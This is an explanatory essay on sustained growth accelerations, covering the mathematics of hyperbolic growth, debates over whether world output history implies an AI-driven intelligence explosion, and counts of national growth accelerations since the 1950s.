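# Hockey-stick growth: how often economies and technologies suddenly speed up for good, and when to plan for it

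## What a sustained acceleration is, and what only looks like one

A hockey-stick trajectory is growth that stays at one rate for a long time, often close to zero, and then rises to a much higher rate that lasts. Economists use the term mostly for living standards. CORE Econ's *3.2 History's income hockey sticks*, a chapter of a free online textbook, charts GDP per person (the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population) in eight countries since 1490. In most of them, incomes had no sustained growth until about 1800. The United Kingdom's line bends upward gently from about 1650, China's and India's bend upward only after 1950, and Haiti's never does.

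Some AI researchers now expect AI capability, and perhaps the whole economy after it, to speed up suddenly and for good. How seriously to take that depends partly on how often such lasting accelerations have happened. Counting them requires a definition that excludes several similar-looking curves.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases per year. If GDP per person rises from $10,000 to $10,200 in a year, it has grown by 2%. Each year's increase builds on the last, so a quantity growing at a constant rate g doubles after a fixed time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Output doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, in 7.3 years at 10% and in 2.6 years at 30%. Rich countries have grown at roughly 2% a year over the past two centuries. Economists call growth of 20 to 30% a year, about ten times today's pace, explosive growth.

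A common shortcut estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works at 2% but gives 2.3 years at 30%, which is slightly too short. It also fails when the growth rate changes, as CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale* illustrates with China. Chinese GDP per person grew by an average of 4.52% a year between 1960 and 2010, which implies a doubling every 15 or 16 years. The first doubling took 22 years and the next took about 13, because growth sped up and the average matched neither the slower period nor the faster one.

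Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and it is the most common false hockey stick. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year reaches 7 after 100 years, 52 after 200, 380 after 300, 2,755 after 400 and about 20,000 after 500. On a chart with a linear scale tall enough for the last number, the line is only 2% of the way up at year 300 and 14% at year 400. The chart appears to show centuries of stagnation followed by a take-off, even though the growth rate is constant. If the same chart stops at year 300, the apparent take-off shifts to around year 200.

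A chart with a logarithmic scale, which CORE Econ calls a ratio scale, removes the illusion. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster exponential growth as a steeper one. A sustained acceleration, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate, appears as an upward bend after which the line stays steeper.

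### Four shapes that look alike at the bend

Even on a logarithmic chart, a recent upturn could be part of several different growth paths. The table compares four such paths with steady growth. All start at 100 and initially grow by 3% a year.

| Path | Year 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3% growth | 100 | 134 | 181 | 243 | 326 | 438 | 589 |
| Level jump | 100 | 134 | 181 | 364 | 489 | 658 | 884 |
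| Lasting rise in the growth rate | 100 | 134 | 181 | 355 | 699 | 1,375 | 2,705 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 100 | 138 | 204 | 331 | 625 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| S-curve from year 20 | 100 | 134 | 181 | 352 | 571 | 766 | 890 |

A level jump, however large, is a one-off increase after which the quantity grows at about its old rate. In the table, the jump adds 50% soon after year 20, and growth then returns to 3%. On a logarithmic chart, the path is a step between two parallel lines. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of earlier progress. In a worked example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a technology that has been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years' worth of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than 10 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large.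 By this measure, the jump in the table is worth about 14 years.

The lasting rise is the true hockey stick: growth goes from 3% to 7% at year 20 and stays there. Ten years later, this path has reached 355, slightly below the level jump's 364, and the two can't be told apart by those levels alone. The difference shows over the next decade, when the level jump adds 34% and the lasting rise adds 97%. By year 60, the lasting rise is three times as high as the level jump.

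In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The path in the table grows at 3% a year at a size of 100, 7.5% at 625 and 30% at 10,000. On a logarithmic chart it curves upward everywhere, so no date separates a slow era from a fast one, and there may be no single invention that caused growth to speed up.

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. A standard S-curve speeds up only in absolute amounts. Its percentage growth rate is highest at the very beginning, when growth is nearly exponential, and falls from then on. An S-curve can still raise the overall growth rate for a while if it takes over from something slower, as when a new technology replaces a mature one. In the table, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 takes over at year 20. Growth averages 6.9% a year over the next decade, then 5.0%, 3.0% and 1.5% over the following three. By year 60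 the path has reached almost exactly the same level as the path with the level jump.

At year 30 all four paths lie between 331 and 364, a range smaller than the errors in real data. By year 60 they lie between 884 and 10,000.

Economists who model the effects of AI make similar distinctions. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish between scenarios in which AI raises the level of output without changing its growth rate, scenarios in which the long-run growth rate rises, and two types of "growth explosion." In a Type I explosion, as described in an earlier version of their review, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which includes hyperbolic growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

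### The hyperbolic equation and its end date

The equation for hyperbolic growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is the quantity, t is time, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. The exponent b therefore measures how strongly growth responds to size. With b = 0.5, a quantity that becomes four times larger grows twice as fast. With b = 0 the growth rate is constant and the equation describes exponential growth. With b below zero, growth slows as the quantity gets bigger.

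The end date follows in a few lines. Moving everything that contains Y to the left gives Y^(−1−b) dY = a dt. Integrating from today, when Y has the value Y₀, gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b). At that moment Y^(−b) is zero, which means that Y is infinite. Since aY₀^b is simply today's growth rate,

years to infinity = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

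For b = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Given the growth rate, the size of the economy doesn't affect the result. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put b at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which would shorten the time to about 61 years at the same growth rate.

The result is easier to understand in terms of doubling times. With b = 0.5 and 3% initial growth, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, the next 9.8 and the next 6.9, each about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 67 years, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

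No real quantity becomes infinite, so anything growing hyperbolically must leave that path before the end date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, gives some reasons. The equation assumes that innovations spread around the world instantly, but real ones take time to adopt. It also leaves out natural resources, which growth can use up. Neither reason determines when growth will leave the path, and the acceleration need not end early. The hyperbolic path in the table has risen a hundredfold by year 60, almost seven years before the end date, so a system that left it then would already have been transformed.

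World population left its hyperbolic curve before the curve's end date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and obtained an end date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. Total population was slow to show the change, since the growth rate had been falling from a peak that Roodman puts at 2.1% in 1968, as people chose to have fewer children.

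### The intelligence explosion

For growth to rise with size, there must be some feedback from size to growth. In the long history of the world economy, the usual candidate is ideas. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology supports more people. For AI, the candidate is AI research itself, an argument that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

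For comparison with past accelerations, an intelligence explosion is most usefully defined as a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI faster. Researchers' definitions vary in strictness. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for the mathematical case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stops growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses nearly the same condition for a "software-driven" intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, require only a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into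 months or less.

These definitions can disagree about the same event. If AI made five years of progress in five months and then went back to its old pace, that would plausibly fit Chan and colleagues' description, but on a logarithmic chart spanning decades it would be a level jump.

Good's "unquestionably" is the weak point of his argument. Cunningham and colleagues object that even machines that design better machines need not cause an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may stall for lack of human labour, computing power or data. They express the strength of the loop as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic progress rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient and outside inputs are held fixed. Growth accelerates if the elasticity is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and fizzles out if it is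 below 1. In the hyperbolic equation this elasticity is 1 + b, so Good's conclusion amounts to the claim that b is greater than zero for AI research, which has to be tested by measurement. The elasticity can also change, so a loop could pass the threshold, run for a time and then drop below it.

### What "how common?" depends on

How often sustained accelerations occur depends on the quantity measured, how large a rise must be to count, and how long it must last.

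AI capability, the performance of a single technology and total economic output can each accelerate without the others. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at the narrow tasks of AI research while its broader economic usefulness lags. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. So frequent accelerations in, say, computer chips are weak evidence by themselves of how often whole economies accelerate.

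The size of an acceleration matters as much. CORE Econ's hockey stick is a move from almost no growth to 2% or more a year. Explosive growth would be a further tenfold rise, from 2% to 20%. Over 35 years, going from 2% to 3% leaves output 41% higher than it would otherwise have been, while going from 2% to 20% leaves it almost 300 times higher. A count made up mostly of small accelerations therefore doesn't measure how often large ones happen.

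Whether an acceleration counts as sustained depends partly on how many years the test requires. South Korea grew rapidly for four decades before slowing from about 2000, according to CORE Econ, so its acceleration passes a 20-year test but fails a 60-year one. The same number of years can also produce very different amounts of growth. Ten years at 2% raises output by about 22%, while ten years at 30% multiplies it by almost 14. Growth that fast would matter to most people living through it even if it were later classified as temporary.

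Once these choices are made, the frequency is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and choosing them is often the most consequential step. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations of the world economy in the past 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If the cases are centuries, that is 2 in 100, or one acceleration every 5,000 years. If the cases are doublings of world output, of which there have been about 15 since 10,000 BCE, there has been one acceleration in every seven or eight. Output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace seven or eight doublings take roughly 150 years. The choice of reference class therefore changes the rate by a factor of more than 30, and with only two events, neither rate is reliable on its own.

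How researchers choose cases also matters. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the share that had them as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Base rates are still useful. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people supplement the details of a case, the "inside view", with the record of similar cases, the "outside view". People disagree about which cases are similar to AI. Better computer chips have long powered the tools that design the next chips, so a feedback loop alone does not set AI apart from earlier technologies. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation AI systems would take over. If that share stays modest, the record of ordinary technologies is the natural reference class. If it approaches the whole, AI research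 has few close precedents, and forecasts should give the base rate less weight.

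## World output over the past ten thousand years

The world economy provides the longest record for estimating a base rate. Almost everyone agrees that growth accelerated with the coming of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Researchers disagree about whether these were separate events or parts of one long acceleration, and the two readings lead to different forecasts.

### Growth before and after farming and industry

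Nobody measured world output for most of this period, so researchers start from population. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled estimates of world population over the past million years. They imply these growth rates:

| Period | Average population growth a year | Time to double |
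|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 0.0031% | 22,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.0045% | 16,000 years |
| 5000–500 BCE | 0.067% | 1,040 years |
| 500 BCE–1000 CE | 0.065% | 1,070 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.094% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1900 | 0.54% | 130 years |
| 1900–1960 | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

At the first of these rates, a band of 100 foragers would gain one member every 320 years. After 5000 BCE growth was fifteen to twenty times faster, but the acceleration was hardly sudden. BES-Net, a UN-backed biodiversity network, dates the first cultivated crops to about 12,000 years ago, and in Kremer's figures growth stayed near its old rate for thousands of years after that. Farming also spread slowly. While the residents of Abu Hureyra, in present-day Syria, grew cereals, almost everyone else in the world still hunted and gathered,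 according to the Cambridge University Press chapter *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*.

The farming acceleration shows up in total output but not in income per person. In *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) writes that people who took up wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal. Until about 1500, better technology led to more people rather than better lives. Ashraf and Galor found the same pattern when they compared countries between 1 and 1500 CE: places with better technology and land had denser populations but no measurably higher living standards.

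The second acceleration raised incomes as well as population, so population alone understates it. In his post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used DeLong's estimates of world output to list how long each doubling took. The doublings since the year 0 took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the 15-year doubling ending in 1975. Annual growth rose from 0.07% to 4.7% over that period, but the next doubling took 20 years.

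### Britain's slower take-off

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and for a long time estimates of British output showed a clear hockey stick. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per person hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 1.1% a year until 1801 and by 1.6% a year until 1831.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton and a few other exceptionally fast-growing industries. Most of the economy still consisted of farms, workshops and services, which changed little. Crafts's revised growth rates for income per person in the same two periods were about 0.35% and 0.5% a year. At the second rate, income per person rose by roughly 16% over the thirty years to 1831, compared with about 60% under the older estimates. Growth in total output increased more, from about 0.7%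 to 2% a year, because population was also growing faster.

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues then extended the record back to 1270. Their estimates, collected in a 2015 book, show English output per person growing by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, mostly in two spurts, one around the Black Death and one in the later seventeenth century. British output per person grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1870. Output per person was therefore already growing slowly before the Industrial Revolution, and it sped up gradually.

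The revised estimates still show the acceleration. Kremer puts growth in income per person at 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at its end, and it did not fall back. The change took a century or more, which is sudden compared with the ten thousand years before it but longer than a working life. Anyone watching British incomes in 1800 would have had trouble telling the start of a lasting rise from the earlier spurts that had petered out.

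### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation combines two old ideas and doesn't require a revolution. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it has used up whatever extra food better technology provides. The second is that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that everyone can use an invention once someone has made it.

In Kremer's simplest version, output depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

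Y = Ap^α

Here α is a number below 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or Ap^(α−1). Malthus's assumption holds that at a subsistence level ȳ, which gives the population that a given technology can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous figure for land's share of output, then technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The inventors enter through the second assumption. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, technology grows at a rate gp, where g stands for research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

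growth rate of population = gp / (1−α)

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast. This is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

The result is fairly robust. If ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with about the two-thirds power of population. Growth is then slower but still hyperbolic.

Kremer tested the prediction by regressing population growth on population size across 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should under the model. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the world had fewer than half a billion people before 1500. The slope therefore depends almost entirely on modern data, and any theory in which growth rose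 after 1500 would pass the same test.

Kremer also tested the link from people to ideas without relying on the long time series. Among societies that had no contact with one another, he found that technology advanced faster in those with more land, and hence more people at the outset. This supports the link, although there are only a handful of such societies to compare.

The table above fits the model less well. Population rose twentyfold between 5000 and 500 BCE, so its growth rate should have risen about twentyfold too. But in Kremer's own data, there was no net acceleration for six thousand years. Growth averaged 0.067% a year from 5000 to 500 BCE and 0.065% over the following 1,500 years.

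### Hanson's sequence of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson set out to model a long flat stretch between two bends. In his account, the economy grows at a constant rate for a very long time while a small new sector within it grows much faster. Once that sector makes up most of the economy, total output grows at the new sector's rate. Hanson fitted this model to DeLong's series for world output, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. He tried adding the growth modes together, but preferred a more flexible formula that lets one mode replace another abruptly or gradually.

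| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the preferred fit, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson also compared hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. He then supposed that the next mode would be faster than industry by one of these three factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a world economy that doubles every one to two and a half weeks.

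The three factors agree closely, but the forecast depends heavily on the choice of fit. Applied to the simple sum, the same reasoning gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that within a century or so the economy will go through a transition of less than five years and then double every month or faster. The date of the transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

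The model fits past output well. Its average error is under 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, though it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also refitted both versions to data ending in 1900 and used them to predict growth over the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold in his series. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold.

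The preferred version has also fared worse since. In it, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when output should be doubling every 12 or 13 years. The latest doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he called "somewhat arbitrarily" chosen, to allow for goods that did not exist in 1800. That adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would shorten the latest doubling to 16 years, still longer than the model implies.

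### Roodman's random hyperbola

A plague or a lucky invention can change everything that comes after it. Roodman therefore added a random shock to the hyperbolic equation at every instant, using mathematics that economists had developed to price stock options. His model produces a range of possible histories. In one of twenty simulations starting from the world of 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it has still not taken off by 5000 CE.

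When the model is fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the exponent b is 0.55, the same value used in the earlier hyperbolic calculation, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth corresponds to b = 0, which is eleven standard errors away. Most of the historical values fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's range. In projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability is calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

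The growth of the nineteenth century was a break even by the standards of a model in which growth always tends to accelerate. Roodman tested this by fitting the model, for each date from 1600 on, only to earlier data and checking where the next actual value fell in the range of predictions. If the model were right, the resulting percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Some researchers, by contrast, take the good fit to mean that the revolutions were an illusion. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, argues that a single hyperbola describes the past two million years up to about 1950, with no industrial break.

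The four values since 1990 were all low. By the formula for the end date, a smooth hyperbola with b = 0.55 that ends in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. World output grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019 and now grows by about 3%. The model overestimates growth because it infers growth from the size of the economy and does not use the recent growth rate. Starting the same curve from today's 3% moves the end date to the late 2080s, even if acceleration resumes at once.

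Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest and could shoot up or collapse. In a version of his model that includes natural resources, the take-off uses them up and output crashes.

### Garfinkel's critique

All of these models depend on estimates for the distant past. As far as the researcher Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in the *Atlas of World Population History*. Its authors, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, wrote of their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, compared six long-run population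 datasets and described the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. The six datasets are not independent, and DeLong himself warned, in a paper on the site of the think tank Equitable Growth, that agreement between such estimates does not make them correct.

Small changes in these guesses can create or remove an acceleration. Kremer estimates that 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, while BES-Net puts the population at the start of farming at about 1 million. Starting from 1 million instead of 4 million would make growth over the next five thousand years seven times faster and remove most of the delay between the first crops and the population boom. The figure for 1 CE matters as much. With Kremer's 170 million, growth appears to accelerate, from an average of 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years before that date to 0.061% in the fifteen centuries after it. With 255 million,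 which is 50% more, growth slows from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Kremer had anticipated part of this complaint. He pointed out that random errors work against his theory, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones believed population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, so their guesses were unlikely to favour a smooth hyperbola. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the data are biased towards his theory, but the data are still guesses and so aren't evidence for it.

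Garfinkel also looked for better data in counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to the population in each period. In several regions, these counts show a burst of growth around the start of intensive farming, which Garfinkel found to be weak evidence against a steady hyperbola. But he thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts can't help distinguish the theories at all.

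When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to the standard population figures up to 1700, he estimated the exponent b at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's 0.55. This result counts against the strong version of the theory but is little evidence for or against the weak one.

Garfinkel proposes that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind. Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and unfree, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Industrial societies differ in all these ways, so it would be odd if a single equation described both. As an example of how such a change could come about, Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen. In Allen's account, which gives population size little role, expanding trade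 raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines started a self-sustaining process.

### The replies

In the comments on the post, Christiano conceded the main point about data, that errors in the estimate for 1 CE could easily be large enough to wipe out any sign of acceleration before 1500. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that continuous acceleration needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate modes. He also argued that growth rose gradually over centuries from 1500 on, the one period with tolerable data, which fits badly with a sharp switch from a farming rate to an industrial rate. Finally, he used Garfinkel's list of seven differences between the farming and industrial economies as an argument against a sudden transition, which would require an explanation of why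 all seven changed together.

Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that historians often describe them as a chain reaction. He also questioned how much we can conclude from the years after 1500. A transition that spread unevenly around the world would look gradual in the world total. Crops that European ships brought back from the Americas, especially potatoes and maize, also increased the population, and that increase may have had little to do with any long-run trend.

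Roodman replied in the same thread that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any value above zero produces runaway growth. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero was the more important question. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But he objected that Hanson's version does not explain the episodes. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate until it became large enough to notice.

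This dispute matters less for forecasting than its length suggests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman did his work, wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if Garfinkel were right, the overall case would be somewhat weaker but would survive. He thought that if growth has moved to a faster mode before, it could do so again, and that the theoretical argument that AI might cause this doesn't depend on prehistoric population figures. Garfinkel's own view is similar. Given two jumps so far, he put the odds of at least one more above 50%.

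That figure has no date attached, however. Growth could have a better-than-even chance of jumping again someday and still have only a very small chance of doing so in the next thirty years. Roodman's hyperbola gives a specific year. Garfinkel's critique removes most of the historical support for that year, but it doesn't make another acceleration less likely.

### Why acceleration stopped around 1960

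Both sides agree that growth stopped speeding up in the third quarter of the twentieth century. Kremer's theory offers an explanation if we drop its assumption that population adjusts instantly to the food supply.

Technology improves faster as population grows. If land's share of output is a third, population has to grow about three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. People can have only so many children, so population growth eventually falls short of that rate and income per person begins to rise. At first, higher income makes population grow faster still, because fewer people die young. Beyond a certain level, further increases in income slow population growth. Kremer's reasons include that parents' time becomes more valuable and that they invest more in each child's education. Population growth peaks and then declines, while incomes keep rising.

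Because incomes had risen, more output no longer led to more people. According to Roodman, women had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer's fitted line, extended to today's world population of over 8 billion, predicts population growth of more than 4% a year, but actual growth is less than 1%.

Output stopped accelerating at about the same time, with its fastest doubling between 1960 and 1975. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* asks whether growth used to speed up because the economy was getting larger or because the population was. The decades since 1960 point to population, because world output has doubled about three times since then and growth is no faster than it was. In rich countries, income per person has grown at a roughly steady rate.

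The timing fits, but this is a single case, and Roodman allows that the slowdown could be a pause of a century or so. AI Impacts suggests it might end if machines could substitute for human labour, because growth would then no longer depend on birth rates. An economy could instead spend its output directly on more researchers, and models of AI-driven growth start from this possibility.

### What two or three events can say about frequency

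The record does show that the growth rate of the world economy has risen very sharply before. Farming raised it fifteen- to twentyfold and industry at least fiftyfold. Explosive growth would require a tenfold rise, a smaller multiple than either.

There is no precedent for a tenfold rise in the growth rate of world output within a few years. Output grew by about 0.35% a year in the two centuries before 1765 and reached ten times that rate only in the 1940s and 1950s, after doubling just four times. If the doubling time fell from 20 years to 2 over another four doublings, shrinking by the same proportion each time, the change would take about 23 years.

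Such a small sample makes frequency especially hard to estimate. Even if the two accelerations were independent draws from an unchanging process, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 0.24 to 7.2 events per ten thousand years. If the rate is constant per century, the chance of an acceleration in the next hundred years is about 2%, with a range from 0.2% to 7%. If it is instead constant per doubling of output, and output doubles every 20 years from now on, the chance is about 50%, with a range from 8% to 91%, which does not overlap the first range.

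A third event would help little. Hanson's is the emergence of the human economy from the slow growth of animal brains. That was two million years ago, so including it makes accelerations even rarer in calendar time. If growth is read as smoothly hyperbolic, there are no separate events to count.

We also can't use the recent past to choose between the two ways of counting. If each doubling had a 13% chance of an acceleration, three in a row would pass without one about two-thirds of the time. A better guide is the reason for counting in doublings, which is that a bigger economy makes more discoveries and so has more chances at a breakthrough. For most of history, a bigger economy also meant more people to make those discoveries. That has been less and less true since about 1960, so a 50% chance per century is too high unless something else makes the discoveries that additional people used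 to make.

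## National growth records since 1870

National records contain many more accelerations than the two or three in world history, because each country has its own growth path and economists have comparable income figures for over a hundred countries since the 1950s. Accelerations that last about a decade are common in these records, and almost all of them happened in countries that were catching up with richer ones.

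### Counting accelerations

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, made the count that most later work starts from. They searched the records of 110 countries, each with more than a million people, for accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. A year counts as the start of one if it passes three tests:

- Income per person grows by at least 3.5% a year over the eight years that begin then.
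- That rate is at least 2 percentage points higher than in the previous eight years.
- Income afterwards exceeds its highest level before the start.

The third test excludes countries that are only recovering from a war or slump. If several neighbouring years pass the tests, the start of the speed-up is the year at which a line with a single bend fits the data best.

South Korea passes the test easily. Its income per person grew by 0.6% a year in the years up to 1962, a rate that takes more than a century to double income, and then by 6.9% a year, which doubles it roughly every ten years. The new rate is well above the 3.5% threshold, the rise of 6.3 points is well above the required 2, and income at the end of the eight years was over 60% higher than at the start. South Korea passes again in 1984, when growth rose from 4.4% to 8.0%.

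The search found 83 accelerations. Sixty of the 110 countries had at least one, and 23 of those had two. The median rise in growth was 4 percentage points, and income typically ended up almost 40% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate.

Hausmann and colleagues divided the 83 episodes by the 3,097 country-years in which one could have started, which gives a base rate of 2.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one start in a decade is 1 − (1 − 0.027)^10, or about 24%.

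The thresholds are arbitrary, and the total depends on them:

| Version of the filter | Accelerations |
|---|---|
| Standard: eight years, growth of 3.5%, rise of 2 points | 83 |
| Growth of at least 3% | 90 |
| Growth of at least 4% | 68 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 93 |
| Rise of at least 2.5 points | 67 |
| Five years instead of eight | 125 |
| Ten years instead of eight | 37 |

The minimum duration affects the number of cases most. Raising it from five years to ten removes 70% of them, so many national accelerations are too short to count as hockey sticks under any demanding definition.

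The results also depend on the data source. Hausmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with World Bank figures and could check 56 of the episodes. Forty-six showed up again, 25 of them with the same start date. South Korea's first start moved from 1962 to 1967. The largest acceleration on the original list was Haiti's in 1990, with growth rising from −2.3% to 12.7% a year. In the World Bank figures, Haitian income fell by 5% a year over the same period.

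### Reforms, politics and trade as predictors

Hausmann and colleagues tried, with little success, to predict when accelerations would start, using economic reforms, changes of political regime and jumps in export prices relative to import prices. Only 14.5% of accelerations came during or soon after a broad economic liberalisation, and only 18.2% of liberalisations were accompanied or followed by an acceleration.

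Even the 18.2% is close to what chance would produce. The matching rule accepted any acceleration that started between one year before the reform and five years after it. Accelerations start at a rate of 2.7% a year, so a randomly chosen seven-year window contains a start about 17% of the time.

About half of all accelerations followed a change of regime, but regimes change often, and only 13.6% of the changes led to an acceleration. Of large improvements in the terms of trade, 5.1% did. Exports, imports and investment rose at about the same time as growth, so they are poor warnings of an acceleration.

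Combining the predictors in one statistical model still didn't predict accelerations well. The model's average predicted probability was 10% for the accelerations that happened, compared with 6.6% across the whole sample. The absence of an obvious cause is therefore weak evidence that growth won't accelerate, at least in countries with room to catch up.

### What other filters and tests changed

Jong-A-Pin (2006), in *Political Regime Change, Economic Reform and Growth Accelerations*, objected to the start dates. In 18 of the 83 episodes, income fell in the first year, and in 27, growth had been faster the year before. Jong-A-Pin therefore required growth to pick up in the first year, which gave 84 accelerations. Only 28 of them start in the same year as in the original list, and another 31 start one year earlier or later.

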